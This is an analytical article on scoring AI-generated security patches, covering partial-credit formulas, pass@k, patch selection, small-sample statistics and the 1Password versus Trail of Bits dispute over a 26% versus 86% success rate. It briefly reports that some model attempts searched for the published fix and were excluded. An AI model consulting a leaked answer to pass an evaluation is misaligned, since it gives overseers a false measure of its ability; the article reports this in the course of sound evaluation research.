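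| B: rejects only 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | success | 1 |
| C: returns before parsing | 1 | 0 | 1 | failure | 2/3 |
| D: changes nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 | failure | 2/3 |

Patch D is the original vulnerable code, and it gets two-thirds of the marks. A majority vote among the three checks would accept all four patches.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If the exploit test has weight *e* and the functional tests have weight *f*, patch D scores 1 − *e* and patch C scores 1 − *f*. Since *e* and *f* add up to at most 1, at least one of these two useless patches scores 1/2 or higher.

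Requiring a patch to pass every check rejects both C and D but still accepts B, because no check in the table can detect B's flaw. Wrong rejections also accumulate under this rule. If three checks each wrongly reject 5% of good patches, and their mistakes are independent, together they reject about 14% of good patches (1 − 0.95³).

### The Security Repair Score

*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) applied both rules to the same patches. A Gemini Flash model (the paper calls it 2.0 in some places and 3.0 in others) wrote five patches for each of 64 Java vulnerabilities from Vul4J. One run timed out, which left 319 patches.

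| Outcome | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed everything | 79 | 24.8% |
| Failed both the security and functional checks | 164 | 51.4% |
| Didn't compile | 42 | 13.2% |
| Failed only the security check | 33 | 10.3% |
| Failed only the functional tests | 1 | 0.3% |

Al-Maamari also proposes a Security Repair Score (SRS), which gives partial credit:

security = *P* × (1 − min(*W*after / max(*W*before, 1), 1))

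functionality = tests the patch passes / tests the developers' fix passes

SRS = *C* × (0.5 × security + 0.5 × functionality)

*C* is 1 if the patch compiles, and *P* is 1 if it passes the exploit test; otherwise each is 0. *W* is the number of Semgrep warnings, counted before and after the patch. A patch that stopped the attack but left one unrelated warning would score zero for security. This doesn't seem to have happened often, if at all, because the mean security score, 0.251, equals the share of patches that stopped the attack (80 of 319).

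The mean functionality score was 0.832 even though more than half the patches failed the functional check, because a patch fails the check if it fails a single test, while its score is the share of tests it passes. A patch that fails one test in a thousand fails the check but scores 0.999, which was also the median score. The 277 patches that compiled passed about 96% of the tests on average, although 165 of them failed at least one. If the full test suite included the exploit tests, some of the 165 may have failed only those.

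A patch that changes nothing compiles, fails the exploit test and normally passes the functional tests, so its SRS is about 0.5. The 319 real patches had a mean of 0.542 and a median of 0.499. Al-Maamari concludes that language models preserve functionality but struggle with security, but that description would also fit a patch that changes nothing.

Partial credit also changes which types of vulnerability look hardest. The table shows the six types with at least 20 patches.

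| Type of vulnerability | Patches | Compiled | Fixed | Mean SRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite loop | 40 | 100% | 45% | 0.725 |
| XML external entity (input makes the parser load outside files) | 25 | 80% | 40% | 0.516 |
| Path traversal (access to files outside the permitted directory) | 25 | 72% | 20% | 0.458 |
| Cross-site scripting (attacker's script runs in another user's browser) | 30 | 83% | 17% | 0.489 |
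| Permissions | 20 | 100% | 15% | 0.573 |
| Input validation | 40 | 95% | 0% | 0.469 |

The model never fixed an input validation flaw, but its patches for those flaws have a higher mean SRS than its path traversal patches, 20% of which were correct. The input validation patches scored higher because more of them compiled. Patches for permission flaws have the second-highest mean SRS but the second-lowest fix rate, and 35% of them passed every functional test but left the code exploitable.

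Al-Maamari argues for a continuous score because a pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close a patch came to working. But the exploit test is pass or fail, so a patch that fails it can't score above 0.5. Only one patch scored between 0.8 and 1, which Al-Maamari takes as a sign that refining the prompt is unlikely to fix a failed patch. The formula makes such scores rare whether or not refining the prompt helps. On PatchEval, feedback from failed tests more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities that Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed.

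### Formulas that reorder the models

When most models fix only a few vulnerabilities, many of them tie. For VulnRepairEval, which counts a repair as successful if the original attack stops working, Wang and colleagues therefore added a composite score:

score = 5*af* / (4*a* + *f*) × (1 − 0.5*d*)

Here *f* is the share of vulnerabilities fixed, and *d* is the share for which the model reported no flaw or wrote no patch. The term *a* is ln(1 + *c*), where *c* is the share of patches that applied cleanly.

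Wang and colleagues say that they use this score only to break ties and base their conclusions on the share of vulnerabilities fixed. But the score also reverses the order of two models that were not tied. DeepSeek-V3 fixed three vulnerabilities and scores 0.052, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fixed two and scores 0.104. DeepSeek-V3 scores lower because it usually found nothing to fix and only one of its patches applied cleanly. GPT-3.5 Turbo fixed one vulnerability but scores zero because its patch applied only with the more tolerant tool.

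Weights are easier to defend when they represent something, such as the developer time a submission would save. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* reports that the competition's weights reflected this. A patch earned 3 to 6 points, an input that demonstrated a flaw earned 1 or 2, and a judgement on another tool's warning earned 0.5 to 1. A bundle that correctly linked these for one flaw earned up to 7, and an incorrect bundle could lose up to 7. *ATLANTIS* reports that the organisers added up the four scores for each challenge before applying the accuracy factor. A team with 90% accuracy lost almost none of its score, one with 50% lost 6%, and one with 40% lost 13%.

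This sum combines scores for different tasks. A patch counted only if it stopped the flaw and preserved the program's behaviour, so passing one check couldn't make up for failing the other. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the attacks that all the teams had found.

The accuracy factor moved Theori, one of the finalists, from second place to third. Only 31.7% of its patches were correct, so it lost 16.3 points in penalties and finished with 210.7, behind Trail of Bits with 219.4.

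Even a well-designed total can't show why a team scored badly. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-most points for demonstrating flaws, but only 14.2 for patches, compared with 171 for the winner. The team concluded that it had lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission software.

### SecureMind's best of ten

In SecureMind, Wang and colleagues give the model ten attempts with each prompt and count the vulnerability as repaired if at least one of the ten patches passes the CodeQL check, compiles, and passes the developers' tests.

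They collected 31 samples for this experiment and report results for 23 real vulnerabilities, averaged over ten prompts. Success rates ranged from 3.3% for Qwen-7B to 37.1% for OpenAI's o1, with GPT-4o second at 29.9%. No model fixed any of the nine cases that required changes to several functions, even when shown all the relevant code. If all nine were among the 23, no model could have scored above 61%.

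Wang and colleagues also report success rates of 22% to 33% for the ten prompts. These average 28%, while the models' rates average 19%, so the researchers must have calculated the two sets differently.

A best-of-ten score gives little information about a single patch. o1 repaired 37.1% of the vulnerabilities in at least one of ten attempts, so between 3.7% and 37.1% of its individual patches passed. Wang and colleagues also found that settings that make a model's answers more random improve its chance of producing a correct patch, so its best-of-ten score can rise as its answers become less consistent.

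### How extra attempts raise the score

If each attempt has probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* succeeds is:

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With a 5% chance per attempt, ten attempts all fail 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), so pass@10 is 40%.

Researchers don't know *p*, so they have to estimate pass@*k* from a limited number of attempts. The usual method comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). They generate *n* attempts, count the *c* that succeed, and calculate:

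pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, so the fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* are all failures. If one attempt out of 20 succeeds, a random ten will include it half the time, so the estimate of pass@10 is 50%.

Putting the observed 1/20 into the first formula gives 40%, which is right if *p* is 5%. But a model with a 5% chance will sometimes succeed zero, two or three times in 20 attempts. Averaged over all possible numbers of successes, the second formula gives the correct 40%, while the first gives only 34%.

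An average success rate isn't enough to calculate pass@*k* for a whole benchmark. A model with a 5% average might have a 5% chance of fixing each vulnerability, in which case ten attempts at each would fix about 40% of them. Or it might always fix one vulnerability in 20 and never fix the others, and then ten attempts at each would still fix only 5%.

The formula also gives meaningless results when *n* is the number of tests and *c* is the number passed, as in some implementations described in *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 98%, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%, though neither program works. In the paper's small trial on five real programming tasks, the agent passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests but completed only one task.

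Jiang and colleagues point out that an engineer usually runs an agent once and needs it to work. They propose "reliability@k", which applies the same formula to complete, independent runs. But with *k* = 5, this measures the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds, so their argument supports using *k* = 1 instead. Garg and Degiovanni gave each model one attempt for a similar reason.

Running a model several times helps measure its single-attempt rate more precisely. Al-Maamari's 24.8% averages all five patches per vulnerability, so it isn't comparable with SecureMind's 37.1%, which is based on the best of ten.

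### Choosing one patch from ten

A best-of-ten score is fair if the person using the model can tell which of the ten patches is good. A developer with a working exploit and a test suite can run both on every patch. But SecureMind chooses the patch using the developers' tests, which don't exist for a new vulnerability.

Weaker checks can't reliably pick the right patch. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a good patch like A, a 5% chance of producing a false pass like B, and a 90% chance of failing the available tests. The developer keeps the first patch that passes:

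| | One attempt | Up to ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer installs a good patch | 5% | 33% |
| Developer installs a false pass | 5% | 33% |
| No patch passes | 90% | 35% |

In this invented example, pass@10 is 40%, but the developer installs a good patch only 33% of the time and one that leaves the flaw another 33% of the time. In a real case, the expert review of the DARPA competition's vulnerabilities, 38–46% of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong.

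Some systems choose a patch by majority vote. Agentless, a repair system, removes formatting differences between its patches and submits one from the largest group of identical patches, according to *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025). Others group similar patches. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes CodeShellAgent, which converts each patch into a vector and picks the one nearest the centre of the largest cluster.

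Voting helps if the model is usually right. Suppose each of five attempts produces either the correct patch or one particular wrong patch. If the correct patch appears 60% of the time, it wins the vote 68% of the time, but if it appears 40% of the time, it wins only 32% of the time. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* warns that voting ignores what a patch does and favours whatever the model is biased towards.

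Choosing a patch by majority vote is particularly risky for vulnerabilities, because models often make the same mistake of adding an incomplete check near the crash. Correct patches can also split the vote, because Agentless would presumably group a patch that checks `n > 64` separately from one that checks `n > sizeof(buf)`.

Shellphish, another DARPA finalist, instead kept its candidate patches and ranked them by how many known attacks each one stopped. It waited at least an hour before submitting, in case it found a better set. This ranking can reject a patch that most attempts agree on, but it depends on having several different attacks.

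### What 23 vulnerabilities can show

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 5 fixes out of 23 in VulnRepairEval have a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 42%, because a different 23 vulnerabilities could easily have given a different figure. One common way to calculate such an interval, for an observed success rate *r* on *n* tasks, is Wilson's formula:

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

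PatchEval's best result was a similar 23.0%, but on 230 vulnerabilities, so its interval is much narrower, at 18% to 29%.

Small test sets are also poor at ranking models. Gemini, the best model, fixed five of the 23 vulnerabilities, and GPT-4o fixed none. If two equally good models differed on five vulnerabilities, the same model would fix all five about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the gap between Gemini and GPT-4o isn't statistically significant.

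Testing more patches per vulnerability doesn't make up for testing few vulnerabilities. Al-Maamari's 319 patches cover only 64 vulnerabilities, and the five patches for one vulnerability tend to succeed or fail together. The confidence interval for the 24.8% success rate would be 20–30% if all the patches were independent, but about 16–37% if all five patches for a vulnerability always had the same result. The 40 failed patches for input validation cover only eight vulnerabilities, so the true fix rate for that type could be well above zero.

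These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from which vulnerabilities happened to be sampled, not errors caused by faulty tests, leaked fixes or a benchmark that favours easy flaws.

### Whether to add a score for reasoning

A model can understand a flaw and still fail to fix it. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* ran a repair system called PatchAgent ten times on each bug it tested and studied the 24 that PatchAgent never fixed. In nine cases, PatchAgent never found or examined the right place in the code. In another nine, it looked at the right line but edited something else. In the other six, it stayed on the right line but wrote patches that didn't compile or didn't stop the crash. A score based only on tests would be zero for all 24 bugs, although in 15 of them PatchAgent found the right line, which would be useful to a programmer.

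The reverse can happen too. Suppose a model says that `parse_name` is vulnerable because *n* could be negative, and adds this line:

```c
    if (n < 0 || n > 64) return -1;
```

The explanation is wrong, because *n* is an unsigned byte and can't be negative. But the second half of the condition removes the overflow, so the patch is correct.

*Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts a vulnerability as missed if the model correctly flags the code but gives the wrong cause. The study tested ten models on 114 vulnerabilities and their fixes, using GPT-5 to compare each explanation with the known cause. Of the correct verdicts, 30.3% came with wrong reasoning. For Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, F1 was about 60–65% for the verdict alone and 29–50% when the reasoning also had to be correct.

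In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged a function but blamed a call to `sprintf`. The real flaw was a call to `strncpy`, which the model had praised as good practice. A developer who followed this report would probably have changed the wrong line.

In VADER, Liu and colleagues use a weighted average in which the fix counts for half the marks, so a model can get the other half with a patch that doesn't work. They also report that marks for fixes correlated above 0.97 with marks for classification and test plans. If that refers to the models' average marks, combining them does little to help separate the models.

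DARPA left explanations out of its scoring. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of vulnerability detection, argues that producing a working exploit or a correct patch already requires some understanding of the flaw. This is reasonable for an exploit, which either works or doesn't, but less convincing for a patch, because many patches pass their tests without addressing the cause of the flaw.

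The best argument for including reasoning is that it can reveal these false passes. If a model writes patch B and explains that "names of exactly 200 bytes crash the program", the explanation reveals a mistake that the tests missed. Explanations may also affect which patches people accept. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), participants chose between pairs of patches. They preferred patches with fixes they understood and believed would remove the flaw, preserve existing functions and need no further changes. Rating a patch one point higher on any of these at least doubled the odds that they would choose it.

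But those ratings measure what people believed about a patch, and a persuasive explanation could make a bad patch more attractive. This is one reason not to let a good explanation make up for a failed test. Another is that explanations are harder to grade. A GPT-5.5 judge disagreed with experts on more than a quarter of vulnerability reports, so a combined score would add the judge's mistakes to the tests' own.

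Reporting two separate percentages isn't quite enough either. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions:

| | Good patch, right reason | Good patch, wrong reason | Bad patch, right reason | Bad patch, wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Model Y | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Both models get 50% for patches, 50% for explanations and 50% on average. But model X's correct explanations always come with a good patch, and model Y's never do. This difference is visible only in the separate counts for the four combinations of good or bad patch and correct or incorrect explanation.

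### A fuller report and its cost

A study can report as its main result the share of vulnerabilities fixed in one attempt, counting a fix only if it passes every check, and then break down the failures. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026), which covers flaws in applications that act on a language model's output, does something similar. It sorts failures into runs that produced no usable patch, patches in the wrong place, patches that failed only the security tests, and patches that broke only normal behaviour.

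With invented results for 100 vulnerabilities, a report could look like this:

| Result of one attempt | Patches | With a correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No patch, or doesn't compile | 10 | 4 |
| Fails the exploit and functional tests | 8 | 2 |
| Fails only the exploit test | 12 | 6 |
| Fails only the functional tests | 5 | 3 |
| Fails only the developer's test | 25 | 11 |
| Passes everything | 40 (95% interval 31–50%) | 33 |

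Readers can calculate any of the combined scores from a table like this, but not the reverse. Anyone who also publishes an average should put the no-op patch's score beside it. A best-of-ten result should go on a separate line, along with how the system chose its patch and how often that patch was good.

Breaking down the test results takes almost no extra work, because the harness has already recorded which checks each patch failed. Ten attempts require roughly ten times as much model use and testing as one. Grading the explanations is likely to be the largest expense. If an expert took 45 minutes over each answer, about as long as the reviewers of the DARPA patches needed, 100 answers would take 75 hours. A study could instead have experts grade a random sample, which would widen the intervals, or use a model judge and publish its error rate.

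The table also doesn't produce a ranking by itself, because a leaderboard needs one number to sort by. The best candidate is the share that passed everything in one attempt, since neither patch C nor patch D can count toward it. Patch B still can, if no test uses a length other than 200 that is too long for the buffer.

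## The dispute over 1Password's patching study

In August 2026, the password manager company 1Password published a study in which only 26% of AI-written patches cleanly fixed the vulnerability. A month later, the security consultancy Trail of Bits replied with *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. It had reanalysed about half of the patches and found that 86% of those blocked the known attack.

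Both companies have an interest in the outcome of the dispute. 1Password sells security software, including a product that lets AI agents use accounts without seeing the passwords. It has also built an AI tool for reviewing code (Barker, 2026, *Scaling security reviews at 1Password*). Trail of Bits and OpenAI jointly run Patch the Planet, a programme that fixes open-source software. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 was one of the two models in the study, and 1Password's paper also criticised a patch from the programme.

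### Six vulnerabilities and 6,480 attempts

In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on six flaws in the Linux kernel, Chrome, the Exim mail server, ActiveMQ, Spring AI and Gemini CLI. The flaws became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models had probably not seen the fixes in training. The researchers chose flaws whose official fixes involved several files, functions or code paths.

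The models worked under three sets of rules: they had to write a patch in one go, could revise it using a validation script, or could explore freely. Each vulnerability had nine prompts, which varied in style and in how much they revealed. Some deliberately gave the wrong cause or the wrong fix, since a developer may be working from a mistaken report. Each model made 20 attempts at each combination of rules and prompt, or 540 per vulnerability (3 × 9 × 20). The total across all models and vulnerabilities was 6,480.

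Both models then graded every patch, including their own, using the official fix as a guide, and the researchers averaged the two sets of grades. The record of each attempt was also checked separately to see whether the model had looked for the published fix, and the researchers excluded the 400 attempts that were flagged.

| Outcome | Share of the other 6,080 patches |
|---|---|
| Fixes the flaw and keeps the program's behaviour (a "clean" fix) | 26.0% |
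| Fixes the flaw but wrongly changes the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Doesn't fix the flaw | 49.3% |
| Fixes the flaw but adds a new one | 2.3% |
| Doesn't fix the flaw and adds a new one | 2.2% |

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) combines the last three rows into a single figure of 53.9%. The breakdown comes from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*. Some patches in the second row, for example, rejected valid input along with malicious input.

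The clean-fix rate was 31% when everything in the prompt was correct and 15% when the cause or the suggested fix was wrong. *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」* (山下 [Yamashita], 2026), a Japanese news report, gives the rate as 24.7% when the prompt suggested no fix and 7.4% when it suggested a plausible but wrong one. Wrong suggestions therefore seem to have lowered the rate more than correct ones raised it. Models sometimes followed a wrong suggestion even after finding evidence against it.

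The researchers describe their expectations in two ways. In the original paper, they predicted that the models would leave the flaw or add a new one more than 30% of the time, which the models did. In the blog post, they say they expected a success rate above 67%, which the models didn't come close to.

### Fragile fixes

More than a third of the patches that fixed a flaw did so in a way that 1Password calls fragile. They blocked the attacker's route to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. The main example comes from Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications in Java, which passed users' text to an evaluator that could run code. An invented program with the same kind of flaw might look like this:

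```java
String rule = "country == '" + input + "'";
evaluate(rule);                    /* can run any Java code */
```

If a user types `France`, the program evaluates `country == 'France'`. But an attacker can type a quotation mark, which ends the text early, and follow it with a command. Here are two possible repairs:

```java
evaluate("country == '" + escape(input) + "'");   /* fragile */
evaluateSafely(rule);                             /* robust */
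```

The fragile repair uses `escape` to make the evaluator treat a quotation mark in the input as ordinary text. This stops the known attack, but the evaluator can still run code, so an attacker only needs a character or a route that `escape` doesn't cover. The robust repair switches to an evaluator that can compare values but can't run code. A careful developer might use both repairs, because an attacker could still tamper with the comparison.

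For Spring AI, both models often escaped certain characters, while a correct fix would have replaced the evaluator. 1Password still counted fragile patches as fixes, and some of them are among the 26% of patches that were clean. Without the fragile ones, that share falls to about 17%, according to Hoodlet's statement in eSecurity Planet's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*.

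### Objections to the setup

Trail of Bits argues that the 26% combines ordinary repair attempts with others that had little chance of success. Two of the nine prompts, which produced 22% of the patches, told the model to apply the wrong fix. One of the three sets of rules, under which 36% of the patches were written, didn't let the model build or run the program. Both models ran at their default reasoning settings, and 1Password didn't test whether higher ones would help.

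The choice of vulnerabilities made a large difference too. The clean-fix rate ranged from 3% to 60% across the six, and Trail of Bits calculates that their average has a standard error of about nine percentage points. With only six vulnerabilities, that gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 49%. Even this interval assumes that the six are a random sample of some larger group, but the researchers picked them for their difficulty.

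The instructions also didn't match the grading. A model given the known attack was told to stop once its patch defeated that attack, but the graders then looked for other ways to reach the flaw. This is a reasonable way to measure what a developer gets from a model with those instructions, but a model told to look for other routes might have done better.

### Errors in the grades

Davi Ottenheimer, in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, objects that the models being tested also graded the patches. The 1Password study's own figures show that the grades were unreliable. People who reviewed some of the patches agreed with the automatic choice among the five outcomes only 65.9% of the time. Trail of Bits adds that agreement was 87.7% on whether the patch fixed the original flaw but 70.5% on whether it introduced new bugs. The two models also disagreed with each other on 36.8%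 of the patches.

Some of the errors came from the official fixes. The Linux developers' first fix contained a mistake, which they corrected one commit later. The graders had only the first version to compare with. flyingpenguin explains that 248 of the 783 Linux patches repeated the mistake, and the graders noticed it in 24 of them. The other 224 are 3.7% of all the patches in the study. Counting them could raise the share of patches that added a new vulnerability from 4.5% to about 8%.

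For the Chrome flaw, a use-after-free, about 40% of the patches with the right general design moved the flaw to another part of the program instead of removing it. The graders passed many of these as clean fixes.

Other errors made the clean-fix rate too low. Trail of Bits found that 8% of the grades for ActiveMQ penalised a change in behaviour that a correct fix required. ActiveMQ supplied about a sixth of the patches, so correcting those grades would raise the overall rate by little more than one percentage point. Correcting the Linux grades could lower it by up to 3.7 points, and correcting the Chrome grades would lower it further. The grading errors are a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 26%, but the ones with published counts don't suggest it is too low.

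Ottenheimer accepts two of the study's findings despite the grading problems. Models often fix the path that the known attack uses and miss a parallel one, and wrong guidance makes them much less successful. The effect of wrong guidance is probably too large for grading errors to explain.

### How often people get it wrong

The study didn't test how often human developers would have fixed the same six vulnerabilities. flyingpenguin points out that the paper describes two human fixes, one for Linux and one for the web server freenginx, and that both were faulty. These are only two cases, and neither was chosen at random.

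Trail of Bits has a much larger set of human fixes, from checking clients' repairs. It looked at the first fix developers submitted for each of 2,265 vulnerabilities between 2024 and 2026, and 283 of those fixes (12.5%) didn't fully resolve the problem. The developers were working on their own software, had detailed reports, and knew someone would review the result. The true rate may be a little higher, because clients sometimes corrected a mistake informally before the review.

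This 12.5% is not comparable to the 51.5% of AI patches that left the original flaw in place, because 1Password chose unusually complex flaws and gave the models wrong information in some of the prompts. Trail of Bits also says that a fair comparison would need the same tasks and working conditions.

Its figures from Patch the Planet describe a third situation, in which agents write the patches and engineers direct and check the work. By 14 September, maintainers had decided on 186 of these submissions and merged 126 (68%). They accepted 91 of the 126 without any visible change to the security fix. Most of the 60 unmerged ones had been replaced by other work or declined because of policy or scope. Maintainers explicitly rejected only four on technical grounds.

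Trail of Bits then searched about 33,500 later changes to the projects for signs that its patches had caused problems. It found at least 15 bugs but no exploitable vulnerabilities. This is encouraging for agents and engineers working together, but it doesn't show how good the agents' patches were before the engineers checked them.

The freenginx patch was among those that maintainers didn't merge. It left one route to the flaw open and could cause a new crash. Trail of Bits agrees with 1Password's criticism of it. The maintainer wrote a separate fix that closed all the routes but introduced the same crash.

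### Objections to the scholarship

Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticises 1Password's paper for claiming that there was very little earlier work on the subject. The paper cites 19 sources, mostly company blog posts, and omits Meta's AutoPatchBench, which had already measured how many patches stop a crash but fail stronger checks. Hussain also lists mistakes in the arithmetic and diagrams, and objects to calling comments from three people in the industry "peer review".

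According to the same post, Hussain and all the paper's authors used to work at Trail of Bits. These objections are a reason to read the paper carefully, but they don't show that any particular result is wrong.

Bressers (2026), in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, called the study "a breath of fresh air" for its scientific approach.

### Why 26% and 86% can both be true

The four patches for `parse_name`, the function with the 64-byte buffer, show how the two measures differ:

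| Patch | Blocks the known attack (200 bytes) | 1Password's category |
|---|---|---|
| A: rejects any length above 64 | yes | clean fix |
| B: rejects only 200 | yes | doesn't fix the flaw |
| C: returns before parsing | yes | fixes the flaw but changes behaviour |
| D: changes nothing | no | doesn't fix the flaw |

Three of the four patches block the attack (75%), but only one is a clean fix (25%). Two people could agree about every patch and still report different figures.

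The real figures also cover different sets of patches. Trail of Bits left out the attempts in which the model couldn't run code or was told to apply the wrong fix. By the study's design, that leaves 3,360 attempts (6,480 × 2/3 × 7/9). Trail of Bits then removed those in which the model had consulted the published fix, leaving 3,067, of which 2,634 blocked the attack.

This selection can explain only part of the gap. The 26% amounts to about 1,580 clean fixes. Even if all of them were among Trail of Bits' 3,067 patches, the clean-fix rate there would be about 52%, so at least 34 of the 60 percentage points between the two figures must come from the different definitions of success. Dropping only the prompts with the wrong fix could not have raised the clean-fix rate above 33%, even if none of those prompts had produced a clean fix.

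At least 40% of the patches that blocked the attack (1,054 of 2,634) were therefore not clean fixes. This figure depends on the models' unreliable grades, but it is close to the 38–46% of passing patches that experts rejected in the DARPA review.

The 86% is high partly because many of the models could run the attack themselves and keep revising until the attack failed. Trail of Bits claims that the models showed a useful ability that the 26% doesn't reflect. It doesn't present the 86% as a repair rate, and states that blocking the attack doesn't prove a repair is complete.

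### The October revision and OpenSSF's assessment

1Password revised the paper on 26 October. The new title covers only patches for "Complex, Novel Vulnerabilities", whereas the original referred to "Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches" in general. The blog post now has a similar title and emphasises the quality of the information the models received. In August, 1Password's *Off-by-1 Labs* page had presented the main finding as a need for expert human review. Hoodlet, one of the three original authors, did not work on the update.

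In its reply to critics, 1Password says it tried to reproduce conditions a developer might plausibly face, including default settings, cost limits and mistaken information. It accepts that these constraints may have limited what the models could do, and suggests testing next whether stronger verification would change the results. It also published all 6,480 patches, including the 400 it had excluded, which allowed Trail of Bits to reanalyse them.

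In December, Yamashita wrote about the revised edition and gave the same main figures, 26.0% for clean fixes and 4.5% for new vulnerabilities. The 4.5% therefore still seems to exclude most of the Linux patches that repeated the developers' mistake.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) discusses the dispute in its guide for developers. In *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, Wheeler accepts the 26% figure only for complex vulnerabilities and notes that news summaries often left out this limit. Wheeler considers the 86% figure "far too generous" as a measure of repair. The guide takes a third estimate from PatchBench, where the best agent solved 59% of the 213 tasks and no agent solved 67 of them. The guide advises developers not to assume that AI can fix every vulnerability correctly, but says AI can be especially good at small, local fixes.

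This is a sensible reading, but PatchBench doesn't supply a general success rate either, because it covers only harder bugs in C and C++.

### Which figure to use for which decision

Each figure from the study can help with a different decision:

| Figure | What counts as success | Decision it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | The patch blocks the known attack; the model could test its work | Whether to ask an agent for a temporary defence while someone writes a proper fix |
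| 31% | A clean fix, with correct guidance | Whether to install an agent's patch for a complex flaw without review, when the cause is known |
| 26% | A clean fix, with guidance of mixed quality | How much checking an automated system needs if the reports it receives may be wrong |
| 17% | A clean fix that isn't fragile | Whether to treat the patch as permanent |

The study didn't include simple vulnerabilities, so none of these figures applies to them. The figures also can't show whether agents save developers time, because that depends on how long developers take to review the patches.

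Each attempt to generate a patch cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8, including the automatic checks. All 6,480 attempts cost about $16,000, or roughly $10 for each clean fix. But the developer still has to find out which patches are clean. The original paper argues, in a passage that Wheeler quotes, that anyone who understands a complex flaw well enough to check a patch could often have written the fix. If so, an agent may save little work on such flaws even if its success rate doubles.

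Patch the Planet's results suggest that the collaboration can produce patches that maintainers want, but Trail of Bits doesn't report how many hours its engineers spent on them. It recommends comparing developers who use agents with developers who don't, on similar tasks, and measuring review time as well as patch quality. Until someone does this, a team can run 1Password's published software on vulnerabilities it has already fixed and compare the agents' patches with its own.

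## What the scores say about the security of AI-written code

Security scores for language models measure at least three things: whether a model can repair a flaw someone has already found, whether it can notice flaws, and whether it writes code without them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 has a score for each. Its score for the third comes from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, in which agents add features to real projects.

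| Question | Test | Result for Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Can it repair a known flaw? | PatchBench, in Claude Code | 97.7% of patches stop the known attack, 56.8% pass every check |
| Can it notice a flaw? | 1,000 pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions | both verdicts right for 18% of pairs |
| Does it write code without the flaw? | Endor Labs' benchmark, in Claude Code | working code in 73.7% of tasks, working and secure code in 14.5% |

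These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the projects and programming languages differ and random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right. Still, someone who knew only that Opus 4.8 stops 97.7% of known attacks would badly overestimate how often it writes secure code.

Repair tasks provide much of the answer. The prompt reveals that a flaw exists and often includes a description, a crash report or the name of the vulnerable function. For `parse_name`, which copies a name into a 64-byte buffer, a repair prompt might include the fact that a 200-byte name overflows the buffer. A request to write the function from scratch would just ask for code that reads the name from each message, so the model would have to account for long names without a hint.

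Models also write flaws they can recognise. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) tested whether agents copy mistakes from surrounding code. In 20 pairs of tasks from C and C++ projects, results differed by an average of 35.4% between secure and insecure surrounding code. In 96 tasks that required a new web backend (the server side of an application), insecure surrounding code lowered the share of correct and secure results by only 3.4%.

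When asked to explain their choices, the agents attributed them to code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases, and recognised the vulnerability they had introduced in 69.9%. The question may have helped them recognise it, since asking a programmer to justify a line suggests that something is wrong with it, and people who rely on an agent to write code don't usually ask for an explanation.

Damie, Ertan and colleagues (2026), in *TOSSS*, found that models often prefer secure code when they can see both options. They showed 14 models two versions of a function, from before and after a security fix, and asked which they preferred, without mentioning security. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the fixed version 86% of the time in C and C++ and 83% in Java. In Endor Labs' benchmark, the same model wrote code that both worked and was secure in only about 11% of tasks.

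The TOSSS scores may overstate how well the models recognize secure code, though. In the pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk collected, the fixed version was longer 87.5% of the time. If the TOSSS pairs are similar, a model that always chose the longer function would do about as well as the best model in the study, which scored 89%.

### How researchers test newly written code

A test of new code needs a request, some functional tests and at least one security test that attacks the code. For `parse_name`, the request would describe the message format. The functional tests would send names of 5 and 20 bytes, and the security test would send a 65-byte name to a build with a sanitizer. A model that wrote the original function would get credit for working code but not for secure code.

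*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whole web backends. Its 392 tasks are based on 28 scenarios, and its security tests attack the finished server while it runs.

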